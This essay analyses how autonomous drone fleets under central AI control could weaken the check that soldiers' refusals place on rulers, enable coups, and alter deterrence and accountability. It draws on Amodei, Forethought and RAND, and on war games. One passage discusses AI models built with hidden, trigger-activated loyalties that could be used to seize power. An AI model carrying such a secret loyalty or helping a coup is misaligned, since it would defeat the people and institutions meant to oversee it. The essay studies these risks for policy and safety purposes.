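In August 1991, senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, declared a state of emergency and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, stayed in its parliament building with a large crowd outside. The plotters had more than enough troops to take the building. But officers of the KGB's Alpha special-forces unit refused to storm it, some tank crews went over to Yeltsin, and several senior commanders stalled. The defence minister withdrew the troops on the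 third day.

When the Chinese leadership ordered the army to clear protesters from central Beijing in May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian also refused. He commanded the 38th Group Army and would not lead it into the city. Crowds blocked the first columns to arrive. The leadership replaced Xu, who later went to prison, and brought in units from other regions to try again two weeks after the first attempt. On the night of 3 June, soldiers, including Xu's former army, shot their way towards Tiananmen Square and killed at least several hundred people.

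The Moscow plotters needed a particular unit within hours and had no replacement for it. The Chinese leaders had two weeks, a very large army to choose from, and firmer authority. Soviet officers could reasonably wonder whether the plotters would still be in power by the end of the week, so it was safer to wait.

Most of the restraint failed at My Lai, a village in Vietnam. In March 1968, American soldiers under Lieutenant William Calley, acting on faulty intelligence, killed between 175 and 500 people there, mostly old men, women and children (Probasco and Jang, *Military AI*, 2025). Some of Calley's men refused to shoot but did not stop the others. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed, confronted Calley, and told his crew to fire on the American soldiers if they shot at the villagers he was trying to rescue. Thompson belonged to a different unit and had guns of his own, so he was much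 freer to act than a rifleman standing next to Calley. The army tried to hide the massacre, but it became public after a former soldier wrote to members of Congress a year later.

These cases support only a modest version of the claim that soldiers limit their rulers. Soldiers often obey terrible orders, and a patient government can usually find some who will. But a ruler can't be certain beforehand that they will obey, and a failed coup can get him killed. The famous cases may also lead us to underestimate the effect of this uncertainty, because commanders avoid giving orders they expect their troops to refuse, and those decisions leave little evidence.

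### Who controls a fleet

Different people can hold the several kinds of authority over a force of machines, so such a force does not automatically put one person in charge.

| Authority | What its holder can do | How its holder could check a commander |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Tell the fleet what to achieve, where and when | Usually none, since this is the commander's own role |
| Authorising force | Release weapons or approve types of target | Withhold approval |
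| Updating software | Change how machines identify targets and whose orders they accept | Lock the commander out, or keep a rule he wants to remove |
| Running communications | Carry orders and data | Delay or cut the link |
| Maintaining and arming | Keep machines working and supplied | Stop work, with an effect over days or weeks |
| Shutting down | Stop machines that are already moving | Halt an operation at once, if the signal arrives |

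Authority over software is the easiest kind to overlook and may matter most. A general can have formal command while a contractor's engineers determine what his orders do. This happened on a small scale in Ukraine, when new speed limits on SpaceX's Starshield service disrupted the country's drone missions without any order from a Ukrainian officer.

Commanders began to bypass the people below them long before machines could choose targets. *Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) describes American generals who watched live drone video and directed individual soldiers from far away. One four-star general watched a compound for two hours, ordered the strike and chose the size of the bomb. Bing West, a retired marine, expected a president to soon ask, "Why do we need these 20 links in the chain of command?"

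The same technology also let more people interfere. Pilots in Nevada flew drones over Iraq that had taken off from a base in the Persian Gulf, and commanders in both places thought they were in charge. Singer also tells of a Marine officer in Afghanistan who had to choose between incompatible orders from three senior commanders. In an autonomous fleet, software would have to settle such a conflict, so whoever wrote the rule would in effect decide which commander was in charge.

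### One soldier and 200 drones

On 20 January 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed a test by the National University of Defense Technology and claimed that one soldier could control more than 200 drones. According to Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch*, algorithms assign tasks to the drones, which can switch between reconnaissance, diversion and attack. NDTV's *Chinese Army Showcases 200 Drone Swarm Controlled By Single Operator* reports that the drones took off from several vehicles at once and that researchers monitored them on a screen. A researcher at the university said the drones could keep planning their own routes when an enemy jammed them.

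Computers have made it fairly easy for one person to launch 200 drones, because the person only has to start them. Supervising them means understanding what they are doing and being able to step in. If the soldier gave each drone ten seconds of attention, one round would take 33 minutes, and an attack could be over by then. Commanding them means deciding what they should achieve, changing that decision as the fight develops, and having all of them follow it. The broadcast is good evidence of a mass launch and some evidence of supervision, although the researchers at the screen were apparently helping to supervise. It provides little evidence of command in a real battle. It also doesn't show that one person could operate the drones without help, since other people had built, transported and programmed them.

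According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group says one person can control 96 drones, and its engineers told state television that the drones could finish their mission with no signal. The institute thinks Chinese civilian work on swarms makes the claim somewhat more believable. If it is true, an enemy could not stop the drones by jamming them, but a court, a parliament or a commander who had changed his mind might not be able to stop them either.

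These claims are about tests, and they come from a government with reason to impress its rivals. In Ukraine, where drones matter most, people still fly most of them one at a time. Morris and colleagues find it more significant that the Chinese armed forces have made drone warfare part of their yearly training.

### Amodei's army of ten million drones

The best-known warning about a single command comes from Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published in January 2026. Amodei runs Anthropic. His argument has four premises:

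1. Rulers need many people to carry out repression or seize power.
2. Some of those people will refuse if an order is inhumane enough.
3. Fully autonomous weapons could replace those people.
4. Unless someone deliberately creates new checks, nobody else will be in a position to refuse.

One person or a handful of people could therefore operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Amodei describes this as too few "fingers on the button". He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but also about democratic governments, whose safeguards against turning the army on the population depend on many people being needed to do it.

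In a CBS interview in February, during his company's dispute with the Pentagon, he imagined an army of ten million drones coordinated by one person or a small group. He did not rule out building one, because an adversary might, but he first wanted a discussion about "who is holding the button and who can say no" (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). He repeated the warning in March and contrasted drones with soldiers, who can question an unlawful command, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026).

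A force of ten million drones would be about five times the size of China's active-duty military, the world's largest. That number is plausible for cheap drones, since Ukraine claims it can make more than eight million a year, but nobody can coordinate that many. If one person approved one target a minute for eight hours every day, approving ten million targets would take 57 years. The commander would therefore have to leave nearly every decision to software, and the commander's power would lie in setting its goals.

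The first premise is hard to dispute, and the second is true some of the time, as Moscow and Beijing show. The third is a forecast, and Amodei himself told CBS that current AI is nowhere near reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He treats reliability and oversight as separate problems, but progress on reliability makes the lack of oversight more dangerous, because an army that often shoots the wrong people is of limited use to someone planning a coup. The fourth premise is the one governments can change. Amodei suggests more immediate oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive.

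Amodei has a commercial interest in the subject, though it is unclear which position that interest favours. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, and that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses the company of exaggerating risks to obtain regulation that would hurt open models. That might explain why Amodei stresses danger in general. It explains less well why his essay lists AI companies among the possible abusers, or why he would turn down military work.

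### How a small group could seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson co-wrote, gives a fuller account. It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. These capabilities are well beyond present systems.

Such AI could be openly loyal to one leader, as when a president insists that military machines obey him as commander-in-chief. It could also be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. The head of an AI company might order his AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, and each generation would pass it to the next until it reached the army's AI. Even without either kind of loyalty, a few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup or design weapons that nobody else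 could match.

Forethought describes four ways to take power with military machines. A leader could use a command structure that puts their orders above the law, a developer could activate a secret loyalty built into the machines, or a group with much better hacking tools could take over the army's existing machines. Someone could also build a private force quickly and in secret, which would not require the army to own any autonomous weapons.

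The flawed command structure seems the most plausible of these because it requires no deception. A government in a hurry could buy machines that must obey both the law and the president without specifying which takes priority. Secret loyalties are harder to judge. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims until a certain trigger appears, but Forethought says such deception is still basic and easy to discover. A secret army looks least likely in the near future, since factories, power supplies and parts deliveries are hard to hide, and the plan depends on a very rapid industrial expansion.

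Control of part of an army can be enough for a coup. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. A country could therefore be vulnerable to a coup using autonomous forces even if most of its soldiers were human.

### Dividing the command

The obvious remedy is to prevent any one person from controlling too many machines, and Forethought suggests two ways to do this. The army could divide the fleet among many officers, so that a general would still have to work through human subordinates. Or it could keep the fleet together and require several people to approve any order given to it, possibly with a court able to veto unlawful orders.

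Suppose five officers each command a fifth of the fleet, and each independently has a 10% chance of being willing to join a coup. If a coup needs three-fifths of the fleet, the chance that enough officers are willing is about 0.9%. If one-fifth is enough to seize the capital before the others react, the chance that at least one officer is willing is 41%, so dividing the fleet is worse than leaving it with one officer, where the chance is 10%.

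Joint approval avoids that problem but can slow down a legitimate defence. If each officer is out of reach 5% of the time, all five are available only 77% of the time. If any three of the five could approve an order, the chance that enough of them would be willing to join a plot would be 0.9%, and at least three would be available 99.9% of the time. As with the 50 officers, these results depend heavily on the officers being independent of one another. If a president appointed all five for their personal loyalty, the arrangement would be much closer to a single command.

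Governments that feared coups have long used one armed force to check another. The political scientist Erica De Bruin found that these counterweights make coups more likely to fail, but that creating a new one can provoke a coup attempt because officers resent losing power. An army might react the same way to a separate autonomous force.

### Human cruelty and human labour

One objection to this argument is that human soldiers massacred the civilians at My Lai, and a machine that never panics or wants revenge might do better. Probasco and Jang imagine a drone in Thompson's place that could tell civilians from fighters. It might advise the soldiers to stop, report them to headquarters if they ignored it, or, at the extreme, threaten to shoot them. Threatening to shoot would turn the drone from a coach into an enforcer, and Probasco and Jang do not claim to know whether it would reduce harm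 to civilians.

The objection is a good one for crimes that soldiers commit on their own. But the killing in Beijing followed from a decision at the top, and better discipline would only have made it quicker. A single command could reduce crimes that soldiers commit without orders while making it easier to carry out those ordered from above.

An enforcer drone would work just as well for a government that wanted soldiers to shoot. AI could therefore weaken the human check on a ruler without replacing any soldiers. Probasco and Jang think Russian and Chinese leaders in particular might use technical systems to depend less on the judgement of junior soldiers. Suppose constant monitoring cut each officer's chance of refusing from 5% to 1%. The order that needed all 50 officers would then succeed 61% of the time instead of 8%.

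An autonomous fleet would still need mechanics, armourers, programmers and factory workers, all of whom could refuse to work. Their refusal would be a serious obstacle to ruling a country for years, but a much smaller one to seizing it. If a tenth of the working machines broke down each day and nobody repaired them, 73% would still be working after three days, about as long as the Moscow coup of 1991 lasted. The mechanics might also not know about an attack until it was in the news, since they would be in a hangar and couldn't see the targets as a soldier at a barricade can.

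Support workers would matter more if the machines used up their ammunition or if the public resisted for months. Forethought expects that even then robots could eventually take over maintenance and production, and that AI workers could defeat a general strike. That is possible with AGI and good robots, but autonomous weapons alone would not be enough. Until robots and AI can do this work, a ruler with a drone army would need a fairly large part of the population to keep working.

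### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Developers could also build machines that refuse unlawful orders. Forethought recommends this, and more tentatively suggests a ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens. If the rule worked, it could be a much stronger check than human conscience, because the Chinese leadership could replace General Xu, but replacing one drone with another that ran the same software would achieve nothing.

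The same uniformity makes the rule fragile. If a million machines run the same model, and that model has a 5% chance of obeying an unlawful order, there is a 5% chance that the entire fleet obeys. Using models from several developers would help if they failed independently, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes Amodei's warning that AI companies use similar training methods, which may fail together. Mowshowitz adds that power among people stays somewhat balanced partly because each person can be in only one place and has to coordinate with others, a limit that would hardly apply to copies of one model.

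A machine designed to refuse unlawful orders would also have to identify them. A president could make an unlawful order look lawful by describing protesters as armed foreign agents, supplying false intelligence, or finding a lawyer to write a convincing justification. In a constitutional crisis, the courts and the president might disagree about what the law required. Armies have a reason to resist machines that can refuse orders, since people could die if a weapon wrongly refused to fire in a war.

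Someone would have to decide such cases, and Forethought finds a problem with each candidate. If machines followed the intentions of whoever wrote the rule, that person would have enormous power, because they could have meant things nobody else could see in the text. If machines deferred to a committee or a supreme court, its members could stage the coup themselves. A human army would probably ignore judges who declared themselves the government, since people obey courts partly because judges are normally reasonable. If machines interpreted the text on their own, a clever lawyer might find a loophole. Forethought recommends testing the rules beforehand on a huge number of strange cases, which would reduce the danger, though no set of tests can cover everything.

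The power to change the rule matters at least as much as its wording. The Chinese leadership took two weeks to find troops who would obey, but someone able to update a fleet's software could stop it from refusing orders overnight. A country could require several institutions to approve each update, then wait a set period before installing it. Developers could also record a digital fingerprint of the approved model and give copies to the legislature and the courts, whose inspectors could then check the machines for tampering. The fingerprint would not reveal a secret loyalty already in the model when it was approved.

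Forethought also proposes an emergency off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. This would help against a hidden loyalty only if the signal could reach the machines and the coup plotters did not control the switch. An enemy would also want to find the switch.

### From one country to others

Amodei warns that several countries could each have powerful AI and hold one another in check, yet all use it to repress their own people. Their rivalry could make this more likely, because a government that fears falling behind might deploy autonomous weapons before settling who controls them.

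Forethought thinks the leaders of a coup in the country that leads in AI might go on to control the rest of the world. The country would still need to gain a decisive advantage over the others, but a coup might make that more likely. Davidson's main reason to doubt that one country could outgrow the rest of the world was that its technology could spread. Stopping that spread would require tight national coordination, which a small group that had seized power could impose.

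An embargo can be more likely to hold when one group controls every company that must obey it. Suppose it works only if ten companies all obey, and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying. The embargo then has about a 35% chance of holding. If one ruling group controls all ten companies and is 90% likely to keep to the policy, that chance rises to 90%.

A ruling group might be less disciplined than this suggests. Its members could sell technology privately to enrich themselves, and researchers might flee the country unless AI had already made them unnecessary. The group's control would also stop at the border, so foreign companies could keep supplying the followers.

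## How a centrally controlled force would alter deterrence between states

If one person controlled a country's military force, other governments would also have to judge whether they could still deter a ruler who would lose machines instead of people, and whether his sole control made the force more dangerous or more fragile.

### When an attack is worth its cost

In the simplest account of deterrence, a state attacks when

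p × V > C.

Here p is the attack's chance of success, V is the prize's value, and C is the expected cost, including lives, money, political trouble at home and retaliation. If the prize is worth 100 and the chance of success is 50%, the expected gain is 50, so an expected cost of 60 deters the attack but 40 does not.

Suppose a state has a 50% chance of winning a prize it values at 100, and expects losses of 60 whether or not its attack succeeds: 25 from dead soldiers and the anger at home over them, 20 from equipment and lost trade, and 15 from retaliation. If machines replace most of the soldiers and the 25 falls to 5, the total falls to 40. That is less than the expected gain of 50, so the attack becomes worthwhile. The attacker now needs a chance of success above 40%, so the defender can restore deterrence with an autonomous force of its own that cuts that chance to 35%.

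Defenders used to rely heavily on the threat of killing an attacker's troops. Threatening to destroy machines is a weak deterrent if the attacker can build more, so the defender has to make the attack fail or threaten things the attacker still values, such as its power stations. Making the attack fail may be possible, since Latvian intelligence thinks drones have made a breakthrough in Ukraine less likely.

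RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation, uses a game-theoretic model of major powers confronting each other over a third country. It identifies three ways autonomous weapons could make war more likely: a better chance of success (a higher p in the rule above), a lower economic cost (a lower C) and a larger political benefit from fighting (a higher V). None of these effects is certain. The dissertation recommends that the United States respond by improving its own chances of winning and making mobilisation cheaper, rather than by reducing the economic cost of fighting. This fits the rule, because an attacker's chance of success falls if American forces are likely to arrive and win.

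The dissertation also found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a military intervention in one scenario. The 25 may therefore be too high for Russia, which has kept fighting in Ukraine despite enormous casualties. There is more evidence of an effect in the United States. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg cites research showing that American presidents, officials and voters are more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. Other studies suggest, however, that voters care more about a war's aims and its chance of success than about casualties. Machines would lower the threshold for war most in countries where fear of casualties now keeps it high.

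### Losing a drone instead of a crew

States may also find it easier to hold back after an attack that destroys only machines. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, the United States replied with a cyberattack, and President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board.

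Lin-Greenberg tested this pattern in seven war games with 28 players who had military experience. Each team had 30 minutes to plan an American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. For four teams the aircraft was a Predator drone, and for the other three it was a crewed plane whose four occupants had all died.

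None of the teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, and all three that lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, the chance that the three teams recommending strikes, out of seven, would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3%. Players who lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." The players who lost a drone still wanted to discourage further attacks, for example by threatening sanctions or sending fighter escorts with the next drones.

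Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers about a similar incident. They too preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived, so deaths alone don't seem to explain the difference.

These results are good evidence of how American officers might react to losing one aircraft. They are weaker evidence about civilian leaders or officers from other countries, and the teams responded to a script instead of a live opponent. People also fly Predators by remote control, and the United States had plenty of them. A state that had replaced its army with machines could not ignore the loss of 30,000 of them, because they would be its defence. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to provoke stronger responses, especially from states with small fleets.

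Restraint after a loss may also encourage more attacks. In another of Lin-Greenberg's games, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones than its crewed aircraft. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports his view that drones create a moral hazard, because leaders start confrontations more readily when they risk no personnel. He expects conflicts to become more frequent but less intense. Whether this makes a large war more likely depends on how many more incidents occur and how much less likely each one is to lead to war. If two states have ten incidents a decade with crewed aircraft, each with a 5% chance of leading to war, they can expect 0.5 wars a decade. If drones cut the chance to 1%, thirty incidents would lower the expected number to 0.3, but sixty would raise it to 0.6.

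### Threats that no soldier can refuse to carry out

A threat deters only if the other side believes it. Suppose a defender threatens damage worth 100, but the attacker thinks there is only a 50% chance that the defender's troops would obey the order. The expected damage from attacking is then 50. With machines that had a 90% chance of obeying, it would rise to 90. An aggressor's threats would become more believable in the same way, so central control could help a state bully its neighbours as well as defend itself.

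However, whether troops would obey is usually only part of what a rival doubts. The rival may also doubt that the ruler would give the order, and central control does not remove that doubt while he can still change his mind. He could try to bind himself by programming the force to retaliate automatically, much as the Soviet Union did with its Dead Hand system. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think advanced AI could make such commitments irrevocable and credible. In survey experiments about a Russian invasion of Estonia, British members of Parliament and the public found automated nuclear threats more credible in some circumstances. But a false alarm would be as dangerous with such a force as with Dead Hand.

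MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that two countries could make their promises to each other more credible by verifiably programming their automated forces to obey a treaty. Central control makes this harder, because a person who can change the forces' software overnight can also remove the treaty's restrictions. The other country would want a veto over software updates, which few armed forces would accept.

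One clear advantage of central control in a crisis is that a leader can restrain local commanders. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without authorisation from Moscow, which nearly led to American strikes on the island's air defences. Missiles that could be fired only on Moscow's command would have removed that danger, as long as Soviet leaders stayed calm.

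### Reactions faster than leaders can deliberate

The defence researcher Burgess Laird warns in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that machines could fight faster than politicians can decide, leaving leaders little time to exchange messages or look for a way out. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by imagining twentieth-century history at ten times its actual speed, in which case the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

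Whether a conflict grows depends on the rule each side follows when it replies, not on speed alone. Suppose two autonomous forces exchange blows once a second, and each reply is 10% stronger than the blow before it. After a minute the blows are about 300 times as strong as the first. If each reply is 10% weaker, the exchange has almost died out by then. Speed determines how long leaders have to notice a bad rule, and at one exchange a day they would have weeks.

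Most weapons are also slower than their software. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs half an hour to travel 50 kilometres, which leaves some time for a telephone call. The danger is greatest where the forces are already close together or where they fight with cyberattacks.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and her colleagues, describes a RAND war game in which the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance China, the dominant power in its region. Every side had autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. In the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong says "it was a different game" once the fighting went on to kill people. The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other without anyone caring.

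RAND's game shows one way machines could draw people into a larger war. It cannot show how likely that is, because RAND ran no comparison game without autonomous systems. The game also reflected how people imagined such weapons would behave, since no country had a large autonomous fleet whose behaviour the designers could copy.

In *Algorithmic Stability*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a more controlled test it ran in 2023. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, had to defend an ally against a nuclear-armed rival. Only some knew how advanced the rival's AI was. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and most players in both groups combined several kinds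 of pressure.

CSIS treats this as evidence against the idea that AI is inherently escalatory. The evidence is fairly weak because a comparison of two groups of about fifteen people will usually miss even a large difference, such as that between a 30% and a 60% chance of choosing an option. The experiment also varied what players knew about their rival's AI, not how fast its weapons could act, so it provides little evidence about two fleets already firing at each other.

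CSIS doubts that any senior leader would hand over all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis. But a leader who keeps the decision to go to war may still let machines decide when to return fire, and may ask AI for advice because time is short. The first version of *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices largely agreed with the experts', but there were significant differences.

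War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* discusses a later preprint in which the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne put some of the most advanced language models on opposing sides of simulated nuclear crises. Payne suggests that training models on people's ratings of their answers, a common method, may make them more inclined to escalate. If he is right, developers could adjust the training.

Simulations like these can show how a model tends to advise, though it may behave differently with other instructions or after an update. They do not test whether a leader would follow the advice or how a model would control real weapons. A model's bias would matter more under a single command, because it could affect the whole force.

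### A command worth attacking first

A single command gives an enemy one very valuable target. Suppose an attacker normally has a 50% chance of winning, so a cost of 60 deters it. It then discovers that it has a 60% chance of disabling the defender's command in a surprise attack. If that works, it has a 90% chance of winning the war, and otherwise 30%. Its overall chance is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66.

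The expected gain is now 66, so the attack is worthwhile. If both sides have a single command with the same weakness, whoever strikes first has a 66% chance of winning and whoever waits has 34%. In a crisis, a government that wanted peace might still attack because it feared its rival was about to.

The defender could program its machines to keep fighting if they lost contact with the command. That would reduce the reward for striking first, but the machines might go on fighting after the two governments had agreed to stop. If the machines were programmed to stop when they lost contact, the enemy would gain even more from attacking the command.

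Between nuclear powers, an attack on a command network is dangerous even if its purpose is limited. Laird imagines a war in which NATO, trying to expel an invasion force, sends swarms of autonomous weapons against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic. Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same command networks. Russia's leaders might think NATO was trying to destroy their second-strike capability, and use nuclear weapons while they still could.

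Laird was writing about American and Russian forces in general, but central control makes this problem worse. The more a state's weapons depend on one network, the harder it is for an enemy to disable some of them without appearing to attack them all. CSIS similarly concludes that states will have to weigh the benefit of disrupting a rival's algorithms against the risk of blinding that rival and triggering automatic retaliation.

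### Turning a fleet against its owner

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a cyberattack, unlike other attacks, can capture a force as well as disable it. Suppose two countries have 100 drones each. If one disables half of the other's drones, it has an advantage of 100 to 50. If it captures them instead, the advantage is 150 to 50. Under Lanchester's square law, the attacker becomes four times as strong as its enemy in the first case and nine times as strong in the second.

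No single intrusion could make half of a human army change sides within minutes. One might do that to a drone fleet, but capturing a fleet is much harder than disrupting it. The intruder would have to send orders that the drones accepted as genuine, change what they targeted, and stop the owner from regaining control. Captured drones would soon run out of fuel and ammunition unless the intruder could resupply them.

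No publicly known attack has captured a large military fleet. Iran obtained an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011 and claimed to have taken over its controls, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Even if Iran's account is true, it does not show that anyone could take over thousands of aircraft.

A brief or partial capture of the force could still start a war. An intruder might use ten captured drones to bomb a third country, which would take this for an attack by the drones' owner. The owner would have to prove within hours that it had lost control, but its explanation would sound much like an excuse.

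### What dispersed control would cost

A state can protect itself by dividing the fleet among commands that have separate networks and access codes. Suppose an intruder has a 30% chance of breaking into any one command. The table compares a single command with ten equal ones that fail independently.

| What the intruder gains | Single command | Ten commands |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the whole fleet | 30% | 0.0006% |
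| Control of at least half | 30% | 15% |
| Control of at least a tenth | 30% | 97% |

Dividing the fleet among separate commands makes a total loss almost impossible and halves the chance of losing half the fleet, which greatly reduces the reward for striking first. But, as with a coup, dividing the fleet increases the danger if a small part of it is enough to start a war, because an intruder is almost certain to break into at least one command. Separate commands also provide much less protection if they share the same software.

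A dispersed force loses unity of command, which matters most in battle. If 100 drones fight as ten groups of ten and the enemy can defeat the groups one at a time, then under the square law they have only a tenth of the strength they would have together. An enemy that kept 100 equally good drones together would destroy them all and have about 95 left.

Dispersed commands are also harder to stop. If each of ten commands has a 99% chance of obeying a ceasefire promptly, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will not. Any of them could repeat what the Soviet officers did in Cuba.

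One compromise could let the centre stop the whole fleet but require local commanders to confirm any order to attack. An intruder at the centre could then halt the fleet but not attack with it. But a sudden halt might be as useful to an invader as capturing the fleet, so local commanders would need a way to check that a stop order was genuine.

### Telling defence from preparation for attack

Rivals also have to judge what a deployment is for. A human army gives clues before it attacks, because it needs reserves, field hospitals and blood supplies. In January 2022 Reuters reported that Russia had moved blood supplies near Ukraine, which American officials treated as a sign that it was ready to invade. A drone fleet needs none of these, and whether it defends or attacks may depend on software, which satellites cannot see.

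Suppose a government initially sees a 5% chance that its neighbour is planning an attack. If medical preparations accompany 80% of planned attacks but only 5% of defensive deployments, seeing them should raise the government's estimate to about 46%. If drones move towards the border in 90% of planned attacks but also in 60% of defensive deployments, seeing that movement alone should raise the estimate only to about 7%. An attacker that relied on drones could therefore prepare while giving less warning, and a nervous government might treat every deployment as a threat because it could not tell which ones were dangerous.

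Design can make a defensive purpose easier to see. Drones with a range of 20 kilometres, based 50 kilometres from the border, cannot attack a neighbour without moving forward. Interceptors that can hit only aircraft are also less threatening than long-range bombers. A state that wanted to reassure its neighbours could buy these instead of long-range weapons, though it would lose the ability to strike the bases from which an enemy attacked.

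It is also difficult to show resolve with drones, because sending one risks so little that a bluffing government can do it as easily as a serious one. Lin-Greenberg's players sometimes chose a crewed B-2 bomber over a similar uncrewed aircraft because it showed "skin in the game", according to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019). Many teams wanted to send both. RAND's war game also suggested that crewed forces may deter better, although players did not necessarily see a switch to uncrewed forces as a weaker commitment.

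Players in the RAND game also tried to show resolve by changing how much autonomy their weapons had. In a real crisis, this would work only if the other side knew about the change and believed it. A government could announce that its drones would now fire without permission, but its rival might be unable to verify the claim until the drones started firing.

The machines themselves might misread signals. Laird fears that weapons programmed to exploit every opportunity would respond to a pause meant as restraint by advancing. Some CSIS players worried that a rival's automated warning system would mistake extra surveillance for preparation to attack. CSIS replies that a system trained on past events would assign war a low probability. That should reduce false alarms, but it could also make the system slow to detect a real attack. A frightened government might also make the system more sensitive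 when mistakes were most dangerous.

Clearer safety rules for uncrewed craft could make accidental collisions less likely, but a government planning an attack could follow them until the attack began. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that expert players in a game run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refused or broke them. Some existing agreements require lookouts, which a vessel with no crew cannot have, and others cover only crewed ships and aircraft, according to Breaking Defense.

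## Who answers for what an autonomous force does

When an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, asking who answers for it can mean several things. Legal liability means a court can convict a person or order a state to pay. Political accountability means voters, a legislature or a superior can demand an explanation from someone and remove them from office. Moral responsibility means it is fair to blame someone, whatever the courts or voters do.

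Compensation, legal liability, punishment and moral blame for a military mistake often don't fall on the same party. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with a highly automated air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The system correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them like an attacking fighter. The United States later agreed to pay $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families without admitting legal liability. No officer faced a court martial, and the captain received a medal at the end of his tour. People still disagree about how much to blame him.

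### What a commander must know and control

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of war crimes that he did not order. A prosecutor has to prove three things:

1. People under the commander's effective control committed a crime. Rank is not enough, because the commander must have had a real ability to prevent or punish it.
2. The commander knew about the crime or had reason to know. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) uses a slightly stricter test for military commanders, which is whether they should have known.
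3. The commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crime, punish it or report it.

Courts have disagreed about how much a commander must know. In 1971 a jury acquitted Captain Ernest Medina, Lieutenant Calley's superior at My Lai, after the judge told jurors they could convict him only if he had actually known about the killings. A commander's distance from the troops can also matter. In 2018 the ICC's appeal judges acquitted the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, partly because the trial court had given too little weight to how hard it was to control troops in another country.

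A commander of machines would find it harder to claim that he did not know about an attack or was too far away to stop it, because he could receive a record of every attack within seconds and ground the fleet with one order. But he can be liable as a superior only if a subordinate committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one. A person under his command would have to have done so, for example by falsifying test results.

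Prosecutors would then have to charge him with his own conduct, as they would if he had fired a missile. That is simple if he sent the machines to kill civilians, but much harder if he made a mistake, because the ICC's offence of attacking civilians requires intent. The same difficulty exists with human crews. In 2015 an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

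### Sparrow's responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a case in which a machine causes a wrong and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in "Killer Robots" (2007) that autonomous weapons would create such gaps, and that using them would therefore be wrong:

1. Armies can fight justly only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for wrongful deaths.
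2. The possible candidates are the weapon's makers, the officer who sent it and the machine itself.
3. The makers are not responsible if they warned the army about the weapon's limits, or if it later learned to behave in ways they could not foresee.
4. The officer is not responsible if the machine chose the target, because he could neither predict nor control its choice.
5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.

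Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act for themselves but cannot fairly be held fully responsible. The comparison also suggests a reply to premise 4, since most people would blame the officer who sent the children. Someone who releases a tiger in a market is to blame for what follows, even if he cannot predict whom it will attack. Likewise, an officer who deploys a weapon remains responsible for the risks he knew about or should have discovered.

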